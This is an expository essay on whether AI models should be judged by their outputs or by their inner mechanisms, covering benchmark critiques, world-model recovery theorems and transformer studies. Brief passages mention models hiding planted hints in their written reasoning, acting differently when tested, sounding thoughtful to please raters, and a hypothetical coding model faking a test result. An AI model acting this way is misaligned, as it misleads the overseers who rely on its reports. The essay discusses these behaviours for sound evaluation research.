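Computer scientists now have their own argument over behaviourism. They mostly judge language models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers. Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that this repeats psychology's old mistake. Konigsberg believes AI researchers inherited from Turing's test a rule of evidence that right answers are enough and the process behind them is irrelevant.

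His main argument is that many processes can produce the same answer. A system could answer a school maths problem correctly by working through it in steps, by having seen nearly the same problem in training, or by reacting to some quirk in the wording. Only the first deserves to be called reasoning, and a benchmark doesn't record which process produced the answer. Konigsberg thinks a better benchmark wouldn't solve this, because any evaluation that looks only at inputs and outputs has the same problem.

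Konigsberg illustrates it with experiments from 2023, in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems. A problem about the cost of apples might also mention 15 books on a shelf. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. He concludes that the models had been matching problems to ones they had seen before. That is plausible, though schoolchildren who can do the arithmetic are sometimes misled by irrelevant numbers too.

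Konigsberg describes this test as a step outside the behavioural framework, but the researchers only changed the questions and marked the answers. The right mechanism has to account for every result, so each new test rules out some candidates. After two tests, only the mechanisms in both *M*(*o*₁) and *M*(*o*₂) are left. Shepard and Metzler, whose study of rotated figures is his favourite example from psychology, also recorded only people's answers and how long they took. He also suggests giving a model some problems with a familiar structure and new content, and others with a new structure and familiar content. A system that reasons should do better on the first kind, and one that memorises should do better on the second. This is a good way to test a hypothesis about a model's inner workings using only its answers.

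Evaluating a model by its behaviour doesn't rule out hypotheses about what goes on inside it. Narrow behaviourism rules them out, but the people Konigsberg criticises aren't narrow behaviourists. He complains that they claim too much about what is inside. A narrow behaviourist would only make claims about performance, such as "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU", a test that covers 57 academic subjects. "GPT-4 demonstrates broad language understanding" is a claim about the model itself, and needs more evidence than the score.

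Konigsberg is right about one way of avoiding that burden, which is to define an ability by the test for it. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". If developers likewise define reasoning as whatever a reasoning benchmark measures, no other test can show that a high-scoring model doesn't reason.

He also identifies thoughtful-sounding answers and written reasoning as weaker evidence than they seem. Developers train models partly to produce answers that people rate highly, so if raters prefer answers that sound thoughtful, a model may learn to sound thoughtful whether or not it has worked anything out. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In one set of experiments, researchers planted a hint about which answer was correct, and the models often followed the hint but gave reasons that didn't mention it. The written reasoning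 is itself an output, and the researchers showed that it was incomplete by comparing it with other outputs.

### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

The strongest result in favour of the outside approach comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

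The environment has a finite number of states. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability. Richens and colleagues call a list of all these probabilities, accurate to within some margin, a world model. They assume that every state can be reached from every other and that the agent can see which state it is in. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent is capable if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

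Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability *p*, and a robot has to choose between two tasks. Both involve pushing the door ten times, with the door closing again after each push. If the robot starts by turning left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it starts by turning right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *p* = 0.7, the chances are as follows:

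| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An observer who doesn't know *p* can offer the robot this choice for each value of *r* and note its first move. A perfect robot changes from right to left at *r* = 7, so the observer can infer that *p* is between about 0.64 and 0.74 without seeing any pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

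An imperfect robot may change at the wrong value of *r*. But if it were far out, it would be choosing tasks at which it nearly always failed, and it wouldn't count as capable. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of *p* is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A task with ten pushes has a depth of 21, because it has one opening move and two subgoals for each push, making it and getting the right outcome. For the sticky door, the formula gives these limits:

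| Number of pushes | Robot with δ = 0.1 | Robot with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last column describes a poor robot, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. If it is at least that good at tasks with 1,000 pushes, we can still estimate *p* from its choices to within 0.05. The formula is less helpful for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the estimate from 1,000 pushes can be wrong by 0.001 even for the better robot, so the door might never open in the recovered model.

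Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler questions are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of *r* openings in a row and a single push that fails. With *p* = 0.7, three openings in a row have a chance of 0.34, one failure has a chance of 0.30, and four openings in a row have a chance of 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. From these two choices, the observer knows that

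p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴,

which puts *p* between 0.68 and 0.72.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. A robot that chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but the observer would learn nothing from its choice.

### Agents with immediate goals

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose the robot can push the door or pull it, and wants it open at the next moment. If it pushes, the observer learns only that pushing works at least as often as pulling. Pushing might work 99% of the time or 1% of the time, as long as pulling works no more often. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough value of *p* from such an agent. The longer tasks reveal more because they make the robot compare how often the door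 opens with a number the observer has chosen, such as seven openings in ten.

An agent with a single long-term goal lies in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer with no prior knowledge of an environment learns about it from the policy that best maximizes one reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, each assigning one action to every state. In almost every environment exactly one policy is best, and by symmetry each is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is best therefore provides 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits of information. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, so most of it remains unknown.

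Richens and colleagues tried their procedure on agents trained in a random environment of this size. None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) also finds that, for a single goal, different environments can make the same actions best and give them the same values, but a rich enough set of goals leaves only one environment possible. This result relies on the agent's own estimates of how much reward each action will bring, which an observer who sees only the actions doesn't have.

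### What "contain" means

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that takes its history and goal to its next action. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent contains a model it consults, although the title suggests this. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything.

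A slip of paper could contain the probability for the sticky door in the same sense if it listed "right" for each value of *r* from 0 to 6 and "left" for each value from 7 to 10. Anyone who understood the tasks and trusted the slip could calculate *p* from it, but the reader would be doing the calculation. Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible remark, might also contain world models in this sense. So an agent "contains" a world model here if the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the result in conference proceedings under the slightly more cautious title *General agents need world models*.

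Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's internal activity produces its choices, so any information in the choices must be present inside. But a key also carries information about its lock, and nobody thinks it has a model of the lock. To show that a robot has something more like a model, an experimenter could oil the door and let the robot discover the change from a few pushes. If the robot then changed its choices in all the tasks that involve the door, including ones it hadn't tried since the oiling, one stored quantity would explain this better than a separate habit for each task.

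The theorem is still more informative than some earlier results with similar conclusions. In 1970 Ashby, who had compared psychologists to engineers with sealed boxes, published a theorem with Roger Conant that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that by this standard an agent that did the same thing in every state could count as a model. Other theorems show that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can describe it as having certain beliefs and maximising some quantity. But an agent that acts at random may fit such a description too. By contrast, the sticky door has a real probability of opening, so an estimate of that probability from the robot's choices can be right or wrong.

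Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. A blind robot can complete the door tasks by wandering at random after its first move, because there is no deadline and it will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It needn't know when it has succeeded, and only has to calculate correctly which task is more likely to succeed. If the goals concerned what the robot observed, it could be a perfect agent without knowing the underlying world. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also consider agents with limited sight, but they assume that the observer can restart the environment, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe.

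The observer also has to know that the agent is capable, as *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes. This is hard to check on the most informative tasks. At *r* = 7, the best robot succeeds 62% of the time, so an observer who saw a robot succeed 60% of the time, and didn't know *p*, couldn't tell whether that was nearly optimal or poor. An observer who watched the pushes could count how often the door opened and wouldn't need the theorem. The theorem is more useful as a proof that general competence requires information about the world than as a way to measure how often a door opens.

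### Taxi routes without a map

An agent can be good at a single kind of task without having a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a series of moves such as "north" and "east". The transformers never saw a map, but the researchers could compare what the transformers had learned with the real street map, which has 4,580 junctions.

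The networks did well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the street map. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of new journeys. A probe, a simple program trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current junction more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues thought that legal moves were poor evidence of a map. Their example was a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

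Their own tests use the definition of a state as a class of histories with the same future. Two taxis that reach the same junction by different routes, and have the same destination, are in the same state. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations for both. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its turns a probability of at least 1%. They called the resulting score compression, and a perfect map would score 1. They also tested what happened when they replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the taxi had met a detour:

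| Training journeys | Junctions the probe identified | Compression | Valid routes with no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A network trained on shortest routes could avoid roundabout ones even if it had a coherent map. But with such a map, it should treat two taxis at the same junction with the same destination alike, so its compression score of 0.10 suggests that it had no coherent map. Its performance also collapsed after a few detours, which supports this.

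The second network is harder to interpret. It handled detours well but failed half the compression tests. When the researchers drew the street map implied by its routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. Random slips alone therefore don't explain the network's mistakes, but its knowledge of the streets was still good enough to find another way round.

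The results don't contradict the theorem, because the taxi networks were excellent at one kind of task and the theorem applies to agents that are capable across many. The evidence from inside also made the networks look more capable than the evidence from outside did. The probe found each taxi's position in the network's activity but couldn't show whether the network used that information consistently to choose turns, and tests of the outputs showed that it didn't.

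### Planets without gravity

A year later, three of the same researchers and their colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

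Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would be, from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's law explains those shapes and applies to much else. According to the law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had made the same advance, the researchers gave it a small amount of further training in which it had to predict forces. A network that had already worked out the masses, distances and speeds should have learned this easily. They chose a test of this sort because networks are hard to understand from the inside, and because even a correct account of one network's parts may not predict how it will treat new data. Evans had the same idea about people, when he suggested teaching a beginner ten sentences to see which others they would then understand.

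The network predicted the forces badly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds, they found Newton's law every time.

This comparison may be a little unfair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer had little chance to learn masses from positions. But that doesn't explain why its predictions followed a different law in each sample, or why some of the laws left out the distance.

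The team found a clue to what such networks learn instead by studying the board game Othello. They took networks that could play legal moves and trained them to report the position of every piece. The reported boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed for their task. Someone who defined the game's states only by which moves were legal next would also count such a reported board and the true board as the same state.

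Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit network to find out why it had failed. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code. At the start of training, the network therefore treated neighbouring bins as no more closely related than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the network had never fully learned which bins were close together, so it couldn't have calculated distances accurately.

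They gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up as it predicted further ahead, so they added noise to the training data to teach it to recover from them. The new network predicted orbits well, but like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions. Then they restricted it to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

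next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so a network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force. Liu and colleagues found that this network did represent the force internally.

So the orbit study shows that this transformer hadn't learned laws of physics, despite its excellent predictions, but not that transformers can't learn them. Outside tests revealed the failure, and examining the network's insides helped to explain and correct it. An experimenter could probably tell the two later networks apart from the outside as well, by giving a simulated planet a sudden push. The network that used only recent positions should soon recover. The one that fitted a single ellipse to the whole history should go wrong, because the positions before and after the push lie on different ellipses. Déletang and colleagues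 used a similar test to find out which of their agents had a memory, pushing them across a corridor.

### Similar scores and different abilities

Two systems can get the same score on a test and still differ in what they can do. In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also examined two networks that other researchers had trained on Othello, one on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. The two networks scored about equally on the usual tests. But the championship network mostly failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and its games went wrong as soon as Vafa's team replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The other network did well on the new tests and still played nearly perfect games when its moves were replaced.

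They also gave seating puzzles to general language models of the time. Three people, A, B and C, sit in a row of three seats, and each clue rules out some arrangements. "C is in seat 2" and "A and B are two seats apart" both leave exactly two arrangements, A–C–B and B–C–A. A model that kept track of the possibilities would therefore accept the same further clues after either one. The researchers checked whether the models could solve puzzles whose clues left only one arrangement, and then measured compression as they had for the taxis:

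| Model | Accuracy on complete puzzles | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 |

Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 did equally well on the complete puzzles, but Qwen's compression score was about twice as high. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the complete puzzles and had the lowest compression score of the four. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may do much better. Konigsberg could still cite the result as support, since success at the puzzles didn't justify the claim that a model kept track of the possible arrangements. But the researchers discovered this from the models' answers to further questions.

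A single score can also hide how reliable a model is. Suppose two models each answer 97% of exam questions correctly. The first makes random slips on 3% of its tries, whatever the question. The second always gets the same 3% of the questions wrong and the rest right.

An examiner can tell the two models apart by asking every question five times and counting only those a model gets right every time. The second model still scores 97%, but the first has only a 0.97⁵ chance of getting each question right all five times, so its score falls to about 86%. The first model is competent at everything but makes occasional errors, while the second has a real weakness, and the examiner can check what its missed questions have in common.

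A model may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and no choice of tasks solves this problem by itself.

### The alternative of looking inside

Konigsberg's preferred remedy is to study the mechanism directly. Researchers can record everything that happens in a neural network, which psychologists have never been able to do with a brain. He admits that the methods are immature and wants them to supplement behavioural tests.

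Some of his other proposals don't require access to a model's inside. One is to compare its answers at different stages of training to see how its abilities develop. Children who have learned the rule for the past tense go through a phase of saying "goed", which they can't have copied from adults. If a model makes similar mistakes on the way to the right answers, it has probably learned a rule too. If it only improves steadily, it may be memorising more and more examples.

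Methods for studying mechanisms are still immature, so someone who finds outside tests inadequate can't simply replace them with a theory of the mechanism. The tests are still limited, because a tester has to think of a situation before trying it and will miss a weakness that appears only in some other situation. Partial evidence from inside can help find such weaknesses. Liu and colleagues could see that the orbit network represented distance poorly without understanding the whole network, and from that alone they could have predicted trouble with any task that depended on distance.

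Evidence from inside a model also needs checking against behaviour. According to Richens and colleagues, researchers establish that a pattern of activity represents a fact about the world by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model acts as if the fact had changed. They add that when researchers train a probe to find a world model, it can be unclear whether the world model was in the network or in the probe. Their own procedure avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices, so it also works on a model whose developer keeps the network secret. But if an agent plans badly, the procedure can miss knowledge that a probe might find.

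A tool that translated a model's internal activity into words would need the same kind of check. Suppose it translated some activity in a coding model as "this test can't be passed honestly, so I'll fake the result". An engineer can see what the model does next, then run it again with that activity suppressed. If the model fakes the result in the first run and reports a failure in the second, the translation was probably right. If it does the same thing both times, the engineer has reason to doubt either the translation or that this activity affects what the model does.
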